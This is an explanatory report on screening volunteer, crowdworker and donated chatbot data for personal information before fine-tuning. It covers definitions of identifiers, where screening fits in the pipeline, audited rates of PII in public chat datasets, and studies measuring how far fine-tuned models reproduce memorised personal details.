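# Screening community-contributed training data for personal information before language-model fine-tuning

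## What is being screened, and at what point?

Screening training data for personal information means searching text for details that identify real people, then masking, replacing or deleting them before training a language model on the text. The contributors are volunteers who write questions and answers, crowdworkers who do the same for pay, and chatbot users who hand over or publish their conversations. Developers use this text for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Some of these datasets are public, so a phone number in one contribution can end up on strangers' computers as well as in a model.

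### Models and the text that people contribute

A language model is a program that takes some text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that set the strength of the connections inside a neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, explains that training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples to produce a base model that holds a broad range of information.

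Fine-tuning continues training that base model on far less text, which developers choose to produce a certain behaviour, such as answering questions helpfully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this stage as requiring a moderate amount of computation and a great deal of labour. Contributors supply part of that labour.

Instruction data consists of requests paired with good responses. An invented example pairs "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?" with "Harden it with ice, scrape off what you can, then iron the rest through kitchen paper." *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a volunteer effort to collect such data. More than 13,500 people took part, and the collection holds 161,443 messages in 35 languages.

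Preference data records which of several replies people prefer. A record might hold the request "Write a birthday message for my boss", one warm reply, one stiff reply and a vote for the warm one. OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked replies this way. LMArena (2025), a website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote, released 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. Each record contains the separate conversations with both models and the full history. Anything personal in the user's question therefore appears several times, and whoever removes it has to find every copy.

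Donated conversations are chat histories that users give away, usually for research. Over six months, one history might include a cover letter, a pasted email from a landlord and a question about a child's rash. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, analysed complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They observe that such chats rarely contain a social security number or a home address, but do record a person's everyday life. Chats that users haven't donated to researchers are also used for training. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, note that OpenAI and Anthropic use conversations with their chatbots to improve their models.

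Seed examples are hand-written samples from which a model generates many similar ones, known as synthetic data, for developers to use in fine-tuning. Someone who wants a model to explain official notices might contribute the question "What does 'The premises close at dusk' mean?", the answer "The park shuts when it gets dark", and four more pairs like it. Red Hat's *Creating skills and knowledge YAML files* sets the minimum at five pairs. It gives instructions for a commercial product that grew out of InstructLab, an open-source project that gathered seed examples from the public. The YAML file that holds the examples also has a field for the contributor's name or username, so it can identify the contributor even when the examples identify nobody.

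### Personal information, secrets and sensitive topics

Personal information, or personally identifiable information (PII), is text that can distinguish or trace someone's identity, either alone or together with other information linkable to that person. This definition is close to the *personal data* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary, though data protection laws have their own definitions.

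A direct identifier points to one person by itself. Pilán, Øvrelid and colleagues (2022), in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, give full names, mobile numbers, email addresses and bank accounts as examples. An indirect identifier, or quasi-identifier, points to one person only in combination with others. Their examples include nationality, employer, town, date of birth and number of criminal convictions, and they stress that no finite list can cover the category.

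A hypothetical contributor chats with a model on three evenings. On the first, she mentions her town, which has 12,000 inhabitants. On the second, she asks about her work as a physiotherapist; the town has 15 of them. On the third, she wants ideas for her birthday on 9 March. Thousands of people share each of these details, but the chance that any of the town's other 14 physiotherapists has the same birthday is about 4%, so the combination very probably points to her alone. A clinic's staff page and a birthday post would then be enough to identify her by name.

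Real records can be just as revealing. Pilán and colleagues cite estimates that gender, date of birth and postcode together single out between 63% and 87% of the US population. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) recounts how this combination identified a governor in supposedly anonymous medical data, because the governor's values were unique in both databases. Rare values identify people more easily than common ones. Krčo and colleagues point out that living in Rhode Island reveals more than living in California.

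Secrets are a separate target. OpenAI (2026), in the documentation for its detection software Privacy Filter, defines a secret as an API key, password or other credential. An API key is a code that lets a program use an online service on someone's account. A password may not identify anyone, but whoever finds it may be able to log in. A user who pastes code into a chat to ask why it fails can easily include a working key.

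Whether a text identifies someone has little to do with how intimate it is. "I have been drinking every night since the divorce and nobody knows" is very private but identifies no one, while "The minutes are with Oskar Lindqvist, 14 Mill Lane" is routine but gives a man's name and address. *Assessing the risk of re-identification arising from an attack on anonymised data* (2022) distinguishes sensitive attributes, such as diagnoses, from direct and indirect identifiers.

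The separation is imperfect. Pilán and colleagues show how information can leak without anyone identifying a record. If every court case in a dataset that involves people of one nationality ended in the same verdict, anyone who knows that a person of that nationality is in the dataset also knows that person's verdict. Ordinary text, intimate or not, also carries clues about its author. Zaman and Garimella removed messages with explicit demographic statements and asked a model to guess the users' traits from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender. A person's country reveals far less than their name, but it is one more indirect identifier.

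Projects also define personal information differently. OpenAssistant's labelling rule covered only details that were not publicly available and could identify the user or a private third party. OpenAI's software also targets information about private people. Neither project's rules call for marking a politician's published office address, although it fits NIST's definition. *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora* (Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues, 2023) drew on definitions from several countries and sorted personal information by type and level of risk. Any estimate of how much personal information a dataset contains depends on the definition used.

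### What models retain and what scanners find

Memorisation is a model's retention of specific training text, beyond general patterns. It shows up as an unusually high probability for that text. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what came before:

P(sequence) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

A ten-token sequence has about one chance in a thousand of appearing in full if each token has a probability of 0.5, and about nine chances in ten if each has a probability of 0.99.

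Extraction means getting a model to output a specific detail from its training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) stresses that not everything a model has memorised is extractable. Reproduction is also not always a sign of memorisation, because a capable model told to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data.

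A scanner is software that marks likely personal information. Its recall is the share of the personal information present that it finds, and its precision is the share of what it marks that is personal information. If a text contains ten personal details and a scanner marks eight passages, six of them correctly, its recall is 60% and its precision is 75%. Krčo and colleagues object that recall gives every detail equal weight. A scanner can score well by catching every mention of gender while missing dates of birth, which identify people far more often.

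### From submission to trained model

Suppose a physiotherapist joins a volunteer project and writes an instruction item about exercises after knee surgery. To make it realistic, she includes a real patient's name and the date of the operation. A person or a program could catch these details at six points.

Screening can start while a contributor is typing. OpenAssistant's guidelines instructed people who wrote replies not to provide third parties' personal information unless it was public. A project could support such a rule with software like OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which is small enough to run in a web browser and so could be used to warn contributors before their text leaves their computers.

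**At submission.** The project's server can scan each item on arrival. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health privacy in donated ChatGPT histories, automatically de-identified every archive as soon as it came in, replacing personal details with generic labels such as [PERSON].

OpenAssistant and InstructLab both relied on people to screen contributions for personal information during review. OpenAssistant's volunteers could tag any message "Contains PII", and human moderators then looked at it. If a moderator deleted a message, the project kept the text but marked it as deleted and left it out of the training export. InstructLab's guide *Triaging contributions*, in a repository that has been read-only since September 2025, includes "No PII in content" on its manual checklist and says that software might eventually take over.

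**Before publication**, a project can scan the finished dataset as a whole. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) reports that preparation of the LMArena release included automated redaction and a scan for exposed secrets. For *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations that users had shared by public link, software redacted the text and replaced user identifiers with scrambled codes, and then a language model and human reviewers audited the result.

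The people who train a model often didn't collect the data themselves, and they can run their own scan before training, perhaps with a newer tool or a stricter setting. When a model generates synthetic samples from seed examples, the seeds need a check before generation and the samples need one after. In InstructLab's process, reviewers inspected the contribution, a model generated synthetic samples from it, and the samples went into the next model update. Any name the reviewers missed was therefore in the generator's input.

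After training, the model itself can be tested. A tester could give it the start of the physiotherapist's item and measure the probability it assigns to the patient's name as the continuation. A high probability alone proves little, because some names are easy to guess. Cooper and colleagues compare the suspect text with matched control texts that were not in the training data. If the suspect text scores higher than all of 99 controls, the tester can claim memorisation with at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, provided the controls are comparable.

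Comparing how often a model reproduces text from inside and outside its training data matters most for short strings, such as personal details, because the model can sometimes guess them. Cooper and colleagues found that, on Wikipedia passages, the open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token endings from outside its training data about 24% as often as endings from inside it. That share would probably be lower for random digits such as a phone number, which are harder to guess than the end of a sentence. Failure to reproduce a name doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorized it either, because a different prompt might still produce it.

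### The cost of a late discovery

While the physiotherapist is still typing, the patient's name exists in one place and she can remove it with a few keystrokes. Early checks therefore take little effort, but they also use the least information. A scanner that checked her three earlier chats one at a time would probably not have flagged her town, her job or her birthday. Only someone with the whole history can see these details together, so some checks have to come later, however much effort they take.

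InstructLab took contributions on GitHub, the code-sharing site, where anyone can see a public submission as soon as it is made. According to *Triaging contributions*, a reviewer who finds sensitive information in a submitted file must edit the file on the contributor's branch and overwrite the recorded history before closing the request and deleting the branch. Even then, according to the guide, the old versions "can still be found" with some effort. Screening before submission therefore matters most for a project that works this way.

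Once other people have downloaded a dataset, its publisher cannot recall the copies. ShareChat's terms prohibit de-anonymisation, but this helps only if the people who hold the files comply. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) instead keeps its data private. The project paid 300 donors $5 each for their conversations, stores the histories on secure servers, shares them with no third party and plans to delete them within three years of its end. Keeping control of the copies makes these commitments possible, but it also prevents outsiders from reusing or checking the data.

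A trained model is harder to correct than a dataset because it has no row with the patient's name to delete. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes memorisation as the encoding of training sequences in the weights, and those weights also produce everything else the model does. Krčo and colleagues consider it currently impossible to guarantee that a model will not memorise sensitive text from its training data.

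The surest remedy is to retrain without the text, since a model cannot have memorised text it was never trained on. If a contribution entered only at fine-tuning, the developer can remove it and any near-copies, then repeat fine-tuning from the base model. This usually takes far less compute than repeating pre-training, but it still requires another training run and does not affect copies of the old model that other people have already downloaded.

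## How does personal information get into contributed data, and how much is there?

Most personal details enter contributed data as part of material the contributor wanted help with. For example, someone who asks for a better cover letter pastes in the old one, with their address at the top. Audits of chatbot conversations have found personal information in anywhere from about 5% to more than 70% of them. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the auditors counted.

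### How people end up in the text

Much of the evidence comes from WildChat, a public dataset of about a million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT's models in return for permission to collect and publish their conversations. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (*Trust No Bot*, 2024) audited a sample of the conversations and printed examples with the names changed.

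In one example, a visa applicant asks for a short, respectful email to an embassy. The request gives the applicant's name, the type of visa, and the name of an official whom the applicant has repeatedly failed to reach by phone. The model needs these details to write the email, but the dataset now contains the official's name as well as the applicant's.

Pasted and dictated documents add personal information about more people. A professor who wants a recommendation letter for a student supplies the student's courses and a mark. An office worker reports a negotiation to a colleague and names the man who agreed to the new figure. A programmer pastes a file whose header contains the author's full name and work email address. Other users paste code with an access token still in it.

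Contributors may disclose other people's personal information that they handle at work. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a search tool for chat datasets, describes a search of WildChat for conversations that contained both personal information and the phrase "Visa Officer". Several came from one internet address, whose user appeared to work for an immigration service firm and had disclosed sensitive information about its clients.

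WildChat's users had to accept a data-sharing agreement and then confirm their choice before they could chat. The clients, the student and the embassy official had no such choice and probably don't know the dataset exists. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes how users of assistants in general also share information about people who never use one. A consent form for contributors therefore can't secure the consent of everyone in the text.

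Other personal details come with the record rather than from anything the contributor typed. An InstructLab file, for example, has a username field. According to *Bowling with ChatGPT*, the archive that a ChatGPT user can download and donate includes uploaded PDFs and images, and a profile file with the user's name, phone number and email address. The project did not collect the profile file, but the paper warns that the conversations might still identify the donor.

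WildChat's records include the user's country and state, some browser information, and a code computed from the internet address. The code hides the address, but conversations from the same address have the same code. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could use it to link one user's conversations, and the search for the immigration firm did that. If a user signs an email with a full name in one conversation and asks about a drug habit in another, the code can connect the two.

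### What the audits found

The creators of the two largest public chat datasets tried to remove personal information but didn't report how much they found. Zhao and colleagues used Presidio, Microsoft's open-source scanner, with a language-processing library and their own rules for names, phone numbers, emails, credit cards and web addresses. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, released a million conversations from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, and from a demonstration of their own model. They say they made their "best efforts" to remove conversations with personal information, but their description of the collection gives no method or count. According to *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), each conversation in the release has a flag for redaction. Counting those flags would show how many conversations were redacted,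 but not how many contained personal information.

Both teams also fine-tuned models on their data, so any personal details left in it could have reached a model as well as the public files.

As an outside check on WildChat, Mireshghallah and colleagues ran Microsoft's commercial Azure detector on 5,000 of its English conversations, taking at most one per IP address. The detector flagged at least one item as personal information in over 70% of them, even though WildChat's creators had already run Presidio on the data. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that the creators took steps to remove the remaining personal details after the team reported its findings. The current release may therefore contain less.

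The 70% figure is based on Azure's marks, which included organisations, dates, quantities and web addresses, many of which contain no information about a private person. The detector also can't distinguish real names from invented ones. It marked a person's name in 89% of both story-writing and role-play conversations, where many of the names presumably belong to characters. But when the researchers inspected rarer categories, such as email and postal addresses, they found that almost all the marks were correct and many of the marked details belonged to real people.

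They were more surprised by translation and code editing, where they report personal information 48% and 16% of the time. Neither task requires users to talk about themselves, but users submit real letters and files. Both percentages match the paper's figures for people's names alone. The detector also marked an organisation in 25% of code-editing conversations, though it sometimes mistook pieces of code for organisations.

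The same team used GPT-4 to label sensitive topics, and reports that almost 15% of queries mentioned a sensitive topic, such as sexual preferences or drug use, that falls outside the usual categories of personal information. One user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk for a very small dose. The detector marked nothing because the question contains no name, number or address. A project that screens only for identifiers would keep this message, even though the user's name may appear elsewhere in the same conversation or in a linked conversation.

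*Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) filtered 40,000 turns from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M down to 166 in which users disclosed something about themselves. A newer detector found no names, emails, companies or locations in some of them. The filter was selective, so 166 in 40,000 is not the rate at which users disclose personal information.

ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had published, allows a more direct comparison because three teams audited it. Mireshghallah and colleagues ran Azure on 1,000 of its conversations and detected personal information in most of them. Serenari and Lee (2025), in *Semantically-Aware LLM Agent to Enhance Privacy in Conversational AI Services*, ran Amazon's commercial detector, Comprehend, on only the first turn of each conversation, and it flagged 3,461 samples. They put the collection at 70,000 conversations, so the rate is about 5%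 if they scanned every first turn, but they don't state how many they scanned. They also found false alarms among the 3,461 and kept them in their dataset.

In *Automated Annotation of Privacy Information in User Interactions with Large Language Models*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found what they counted as personal information in 34% of ShareGPT queries (32,814 of 97,659). They wanted software that could warn logged-in users about what they were revealing to a chatbot company. Since the company already knows who such a user is, they counted any new fact about the user or people close to the user, including opinions, preferences and plans. For example, "traveling" counts if the user is about to travel, but the statement that David works in Shanghai doesn't count unless the text shows that David is connected to the user. For screening training data, this definition includes much that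 identifies nobody and leaves out strangers such as the immigration firm's clients.

Their full dataset has about 249,000 queries and 154,000 marked phrases in English and Chinese. GPT-4o first judged whether each query revealed anything private, then listed categories, extracted the exact phrases and described what each one revealed. The first step flagged about 42% of the English queries, but this fell to 34% when the researchers required at least one specific phrase about the user. Presidio found only 13.5% of the English phrases, mainly because it looks for names and numbers, which overlap little with this definition of private information.

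Two audits from 2026 are larger. In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026) analysed 100,342 ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot conversations that users had made public through share links. They discarded the chatbots' replies, used pattern-matching rules to mark fixed formats such as email addresses, and had an open language model judge the rest in context, with instructions to ignore public figures and well-known places. They found private disclosures in 8,131 conversations (8.1%). Locations made up 39% of these disclosures, and the names disclosed belonged to both users and third parties.

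Zaman and Garimella had a language model check all 1,242,109 messages in their dataset of donated ChatGPT histories, and it flagged 34.5% as containing personal information. Work and education made up a quarter of the flagged messages, and lifestyle and habits almost a fifth. Personal identifiers made up 2%, and account credentials slightly less.

### Why the rates differ

| Audit | Text | What counted | Rate |
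|---|---|---|---|
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | 5,000 English WildChat conversations | Names, organisations, dates, web addresses and other Azure categories | Over 70% of conversations |
| Serenari and Lee | First turns of about 70,000 ShareGPT conversations | Anything Comprehend flagged | About 5% of first turns |
| Zeng and colleagues | 97,659 English ShareGPT queries | Facts, opinions and plans of the user or people close to the user | 34% of queries |
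| Mollaeefar and colleagues | 100,342 publicly shared conversations | Private disclosures, without public figures | 8.1% of conversations |
| Zaman and Garimella | 1,242,109 donated messages | Twenty categories, from work to identifiers | 34.5% of messages |

A rate per message is usually smaller than a rate per conversation or per user from the same data. If a share p of messages contains some detail, and the details fall at random, then the chance that a set of n messages contains at least one is

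1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The share of users who disclose personal information can be much higher than the share of messages that contain it. Zaman and Garimella's donors wrote about six messages per conversation, and the median donor wrote 427 in all. If each message independently had a 1% chance of containing an email address, about 6% of conversations and 99% of median-length histories would contain one. The true increase would be smaller because real disclosures cluster. Someone who mentions a divorce, for example, tends to mention it again.

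Serenari and Lee counted only first turns, which lowers the figure further. In their longest conversations, Mollaeefar and colleagues found that 60% of disclosures came in the final quarter. Long conversations were also more likely to contain disclosures (20%, against 8.1% overall).

Two audits of the same donors show most clearly how the count depends on the definition. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* reports personal health data in about 38,000 of 179,057 conversations (21.3%). Zaman and Garimella's two health categories cover about 22,700 messages. Even if each message came from a different conversation, they would account for only 60% of the 38,000, so counting messages instead of conversations can't explain the difference. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* used a wider definition, which included diet, exercise, sleep and an age given to explain a medical question. Zaman and Garimella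 also appear to have given each message a single category, so a message about illness and work might have counted only as work.

The effect of language is harder to judge because most of the detailed figures are for English. Mireshghallah and colleagues excluded other languages because their tools were trained on English, yet English accounts for only 53% of WildChat's turns. Zhao and colleagues' dataset contains 68 languages, but they list only ten in which they removed personal information. Any rate from the English part may therefore be too low for the rest. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* notes that its model didn't work on Nigerian languages such as Hausa. Zeng and colleagues found private content in 28% of their Chinese queries and 34% of their English ones, but these figures don't isolate the effect of language, because the Chinese text came from conversations between people,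 often about films and travel, in which the researchers treated the first speaker as the chatbot user.

The rate also depends on who is in the sample. Using the same detector and definition, the audit of shared links found rates of 7% for ChatGPT, 10% for Gemini and 37% for Copilot. The paper's counts don't show whether Copilot's users disclosed more or used it for different tasks. WildChat's sample is skewed in a different way. Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that some people used the free service to hide activity that might have got them banned elsewhere.

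Detector errors can make a measured rate too high or too low, and often can't be corrected for. Mollaeefar and colleagues had three privacy experts read 200 of the shared conversations. By majority vote, the experts found private disclosures in 100. The software missed 31 of those and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 100. If it had raised false alarms at that rate across the whole collection, it would have flagged at least 14% of conversations, but it flagged only 8.1%. The 200 conversations therefore can't have been typical, and their error rates can't be used to adjust the overall figure. Mollaeefar and colleagues call 8.1% a lower bound, arguing that people share the chats they consider harmless. That is plausible, but the figure could also be too high, because the software reported locations, its largest category, about twice as often as the experts did.

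### What can be said about the true rate

Zeng and colleagues found that users reveal something about their own lives in about 34% of messages in everyday chats, and Zaman and Garimella found about the same share. The close match is partly luck, because the two groups used different definitions and studied different users. Most of what they counted would not identify anyone by itself.

Direct identifiers are much rarer. Zaman and Garimella found them in 2% of flagged messages, or about 0.7% of all messages, and found credentials in another 0.6%. The real share of messages with identifiers is probably higher, because a message with a name and a job could have been counted under work, and software had already replaced many names, phone numbers and email addresses by the time the donations arrived. At six messages per conversation, 0.7% of messages could affect up to 4% of conversations. A reasonable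 low estimate for chat logs is therefore a few percent of conversations, or tens of thousands in a release of a million.

There is no comparable basis for a high estimate. None of these teams had people read a random sample of whole conversations and mark everything that could identify a real person, whether user or bystander. The 70% from WildChat can't be used for this because it includes fictional characters and company names. Indirect identifiers make the amount even harder to estimate. About 9% of Zaman and Garimella's messages were categorized as work and education, and about 4% as location. Over hundreds of messages, such details can combine to identify someone, like the physiotherapist's town, job and birthday, so the share of users identifiable from their full history is probably far higher than the share of messages that contain a name.

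All of these rates come from conversations with chatbots or, in the Chinese data, between people. They may not apply to instruction data that volunteers write for a project. The rate there is probably lower, because someone inventing a question about candle wax has less reason to paste in a real letter than someone who needs the letter translated, but none of these audits measured it. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) warns that both ShareGPT and the OpenAssistant data may contain identifying information and advises anyone who downloads the raw data to screen it, but it does not fully audit either dataset. *Request access to sharetrawl*, the sign-up page for a collection of publicly shared chats, states that the data contains personal information and requires users to apply their own filters before training on it.

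## What can a fine-tuned model reveal of the details it was trained on?

Researchers have recovered personal details from fine-tuned models, but usually only a small share of those in the training data. The models could have guessed some of the recovered details without seeing the person's data. The risk is greater for details in responses than for details in requests, because fine-tuning trains the model to write the responses.

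### What the training rewards

Fine-tuning on instruction data changes the weights so that each response becomes more probable given its request. It does this by reducing a number called the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the response:

L(θ) = −log P_θ(r | c, i)

Here θ stands for the weights, i for the request, r for the response and c for any earlier turns of the conversation. Since the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, the loss is a sum with one term for each token:

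L(θ) = −Σₜ log P_θ(rₜ | c, i, r₁ … rₜ₋₁)

Suppose a response contains a patient's year of birth, and the model gives the last digit a probability of 0.1. That digit adds about 2.3 to the loss (using natural logarithms). If training raises the probability to 0.9, the digit adds only about 0.1. The loss is computed the same way for personal details as for other text, so training makes the right digit more likely just as it does the right verb.

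The loss has no term for predicting a name in the request. The name affects training only as part of the context from which the model predicts the response. But if one request names a patient and the response gives that patient's diagnosis, the model can lower its loss by linking the two. Someone who later supplied the name might then get the diagnosis, even if the model never produced the name unprompted.

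This difference protects people less than it might seem to, because many requests ask for text that repeats the details. The visa applicant in WildChat wanted an email to an embassy, so a useful reply had to contain the official's name. A translated letter or a corrected CV also has to repeat details from the original. Developers can also compute the loss on every token, as *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did with a collection of student essays. Training then rewards the model for predicting a name whether it appears in the request or the response. A project that publishes its data can't control which loss other people use, so it has to screen the requests as carefully as the responses.

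### Names that appear only in requests

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) tested a case that should be safer, in which training does not directly reward a model for writing personal details. The main dataset was 26,306 German discharge summaries, the letters that a hospital sends to a patient's next doctor. The models were trained to write the follow-up care plan from a letter. To create the safer case, the team masked all the personal details it had detected in the plans. It also used 2,553 German pathology reports and about 30,000 synthetic financial documents in seven languages. The models had 1 to 12 billion parameters (weights).

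To test for memorisation, the team gave a model the 50 tokens that came before a name in the training text and checked whether the name appeared in the next 25 tokens it generated. The model always output the most probable next token (greedy decoding). An "enhanced" version also supplied the first letter of the name. Both versions assume that the tester already has much of the text, such as a copy of the letter with the names blacked out.

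Without the first letter, the models produced few names from the discharge summaries. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the Llama models tested, produced one correct name before fine-tuning and one after. The first letter raised the counts:

| Model | Correct completions, base model (different names) | Correct completions, fine-tuned (different names) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
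| Llama 3.2 3B | 40 (22) | 57 (25) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 (41) | 48 (29) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16 (9) | 21 (12) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38 (24) | 24 (15) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 (44) | 70 (36) |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 15 (12) | 47 (19) |

The rise from 25 to 91 correct completions is weaker evidence of memorisation than it looks, because the number of different names stayed at 15. The model was completing a few names correctly in more places. The rise was also unusually large. When Szep and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning four times with different random settings, they got between 29 and 36 correct completions. The average over all five runs was 45.6. Every run beat the base model's 25, so fine-tuning probably had some effect, but the variation between runs makes it hard to draw conclusions from smaller changes in the table, such as Gemma 3 1B's rise from 16 to 21.

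Fine-tuning lowered the number of correct completions from the three largest models. The letters were private, so the base models are very unlikely to have seen them. Their correct completions must have been guesses or have come from other sources, such as web pages that name the hospital's senior doctors. Fine-tuning can make such guesses rarer. The team had masked the follow-up plans, so the models learned to write placeholders instead of details. Llama 3.2 1B wrote 1,788 placeholders before fine-tuning and 4,507 after.

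Correct completions of other kinds of detail also reflect both memory and guessing. The discharge summaries contained about 231,000 personal details of all kinds. In the enhanced test, the base version of Llama 3.2 1B correctly completed 0.91% of them and the fine-tuned version 0.74%. After fine-tuning, correct dates rose from 1,460 to 1,606, while correct postcodes fell from 591 to none. Those 591 included only ten different postcodes, so the base model was probably repeating a few common ones.

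On the synthetic financial documents, the success rate without the first letter rose from 10.0% for the base model to 11.3% after fine-tuning. The base model's rate is unsurprising because the documents repeat stock values such as "John Doe".

Szep and colleagues also counted completions that matched any name in the dataset, not just the correct one. By this measure, rewording the prompt raised the number of different names produced by the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B from 1,334 to 17,725. They conclude that their main test, which counts only the correct name, gives a lower bound on memorisation. But with the same rewording, the base model produced 17,282 of the names, although it had almost certainly never seen the letters. Any common German surname is likely to occur somewhere in 26,306 letters, so this count mostly measures how many common names a model can write. The main test is better evidence,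 and it shows at most a weak effect for names that occur only in requests.

### Details that appear in responses

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, studied details that training directly rewards a model for producing. They took medical and legal questions from Reddit and had a language model extend each into a longer conversation. In the added turns, an invented user might ask for nearby clinics or an email to a doctor. The replies contain the user's invented details, such as a birth date, an email address or a city. Each user appears in two or three conversations on average. Because the details are invented, the base model can't have learned in pre-training which ones belong to which user.

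The researchers fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They then gave it a user's name and the type of detail they wanted, and used its token probabilities to rank 50 candidate answers. For the medical data, the list contained the right email address in 15.85% of cases and the right birth date in 0.19%. The base model's lists contained the right email address in 7.88% of cases and never the right birth date.

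Half of the successes with email addresses therefore needed no fine-tuning. People often build addresses from their names, and the invented ones are also based on names, though most have extra digits or letters. Fine-tuning added about eight percentage points. The result was similar for the legal data, where the success rate rose from 6.12% to 14.88%.

A list of 50 addresses that includes the right one reveals less than a single confident reply, because the reader still has to find out which is right. The right address was among the top five candidates in 4.64% of cases for the fine-tuned model and 2.54% for the base model. The figures also depend on the search method. Within 50 candidates, beam search, a standard method, found 10.07% of the addresses, while Furukawa and Oprea's own method found 15.85%.

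The birth-date figure is about what random guessing would give. If the users' ages were spread evenly over 60 years, there would be about 21,900 possible dates, and 50 random guesses would include the right one 0.23% of the time.

Furukawa and Oprea repeated the test with more information in the prompt. The table shows how often the right answer was among 50 candidates for the medical data:

| Information besides the name | City, base model | City, fine-tuned | Email, fine-tuned | Birth date, fine-tuned |
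|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.08% | 15.74% | 15.85% | 0.19% |
| Keywords about the medical problem | 12.22% | 19.79% | 21.02% | 0.35% |
| Short summary of the problem | 12.06% | 20.00% | 20.73% | 0.44% |
| Age, gender and similar background | 12.39% | 20.85% | 21.10% | 1.46% |
| A generic case in the style of the data | 7.58% | 22.30% | 21.10% | 0.19% |
| The training record without personal details | 8.03% | 22.63% | 20.78% | 2.56% |

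Any extra information in the prompt helped. For cities and email addresses, describing a generic problem, such as a headache, in the style of the training conversations worked about as well as including the person's own record. A tester who knows what kind of text the developer used may therefore not need to know much about someone beyond their name. The base model didn't benefit from the generic description, and its success rate for cities fell.

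The results for birth dates were different. The person's own record raised the success rate to 2.56%, while the generic case left it at 0.19%. Background information raised it to 1.46%, but this isn't impressive, because the background included the person's age, which narrows a birth date to about 365 days. Choosing 50 different dates at random from that range would include the right one about 14% of the time.

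The results extend to a closed model. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model that outsiders can use only through an online service, and tested it with names alone. The share of email addresses among the top 50 candidates rose from 5.45% to 13.18%, and the share of cities from 2.91% to 8.09%. The service returned the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and this particular test would be harder on a service that returned only text.

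### How much of this is guessing?

A model can complete a personal detail correctly because it memorised the detail, because the detail is common, or because the prompt reveals it. Research on pre-training shows that these explanations are easy to confuse.

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) gave models up to 80 tokens of the text that preceded a personal detail in their pre-training data, to see whether they would reproduce it. The team had checked by hand that all 483 details were real email addresses, phone numbers or IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet). Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the details exactly, including almost 20% of the email addresses and 14% of the IP addresses, but only 3% to 5% of the phone numbers. The smallest model, with 160 million parameters,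 reproduced 2.7% of the details. The team interprets these rates as memorisation and recommends that developers filter pre-training data aggressively.

They did not check whether the preceding text contained hints, however. An email address often follows its owner's name, and an IP address may follow a list of similar ones. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that such hints, which they call cues, account for much of the leakage that earlier studies reported. To measure the cue, they find the longest run of characters that the detail shares with the prompt, and divide its length by the length of the detail:

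cue = length of longest shared run / length of detail

For example, if the prompt contains a fax number that differs from the person's ten-digit phone number only in the last digit, the cue is 0.9. For email addresses, the cue is the average of separate cues for the parts before and after the @ sign, weighted by length.

They tested three multilingual models in 32 languages. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers when given the text that preceded each one in its pre-training data. The average cue score was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When they kept only cases with a cue score below 0.5, the success rate fell almost to zero.

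A high cue doesn't prove that the model was guessing, because it may have memorised an address that it could also have worked out from the name. Luo and colleagues found more persuasive evidence by testing 16,826 cases whose email addresses were absent from the training data. The success rate at each level of cue was nearly the same as for addresses the model had been trained on. If training on an address had helped much, the rates would have differed.

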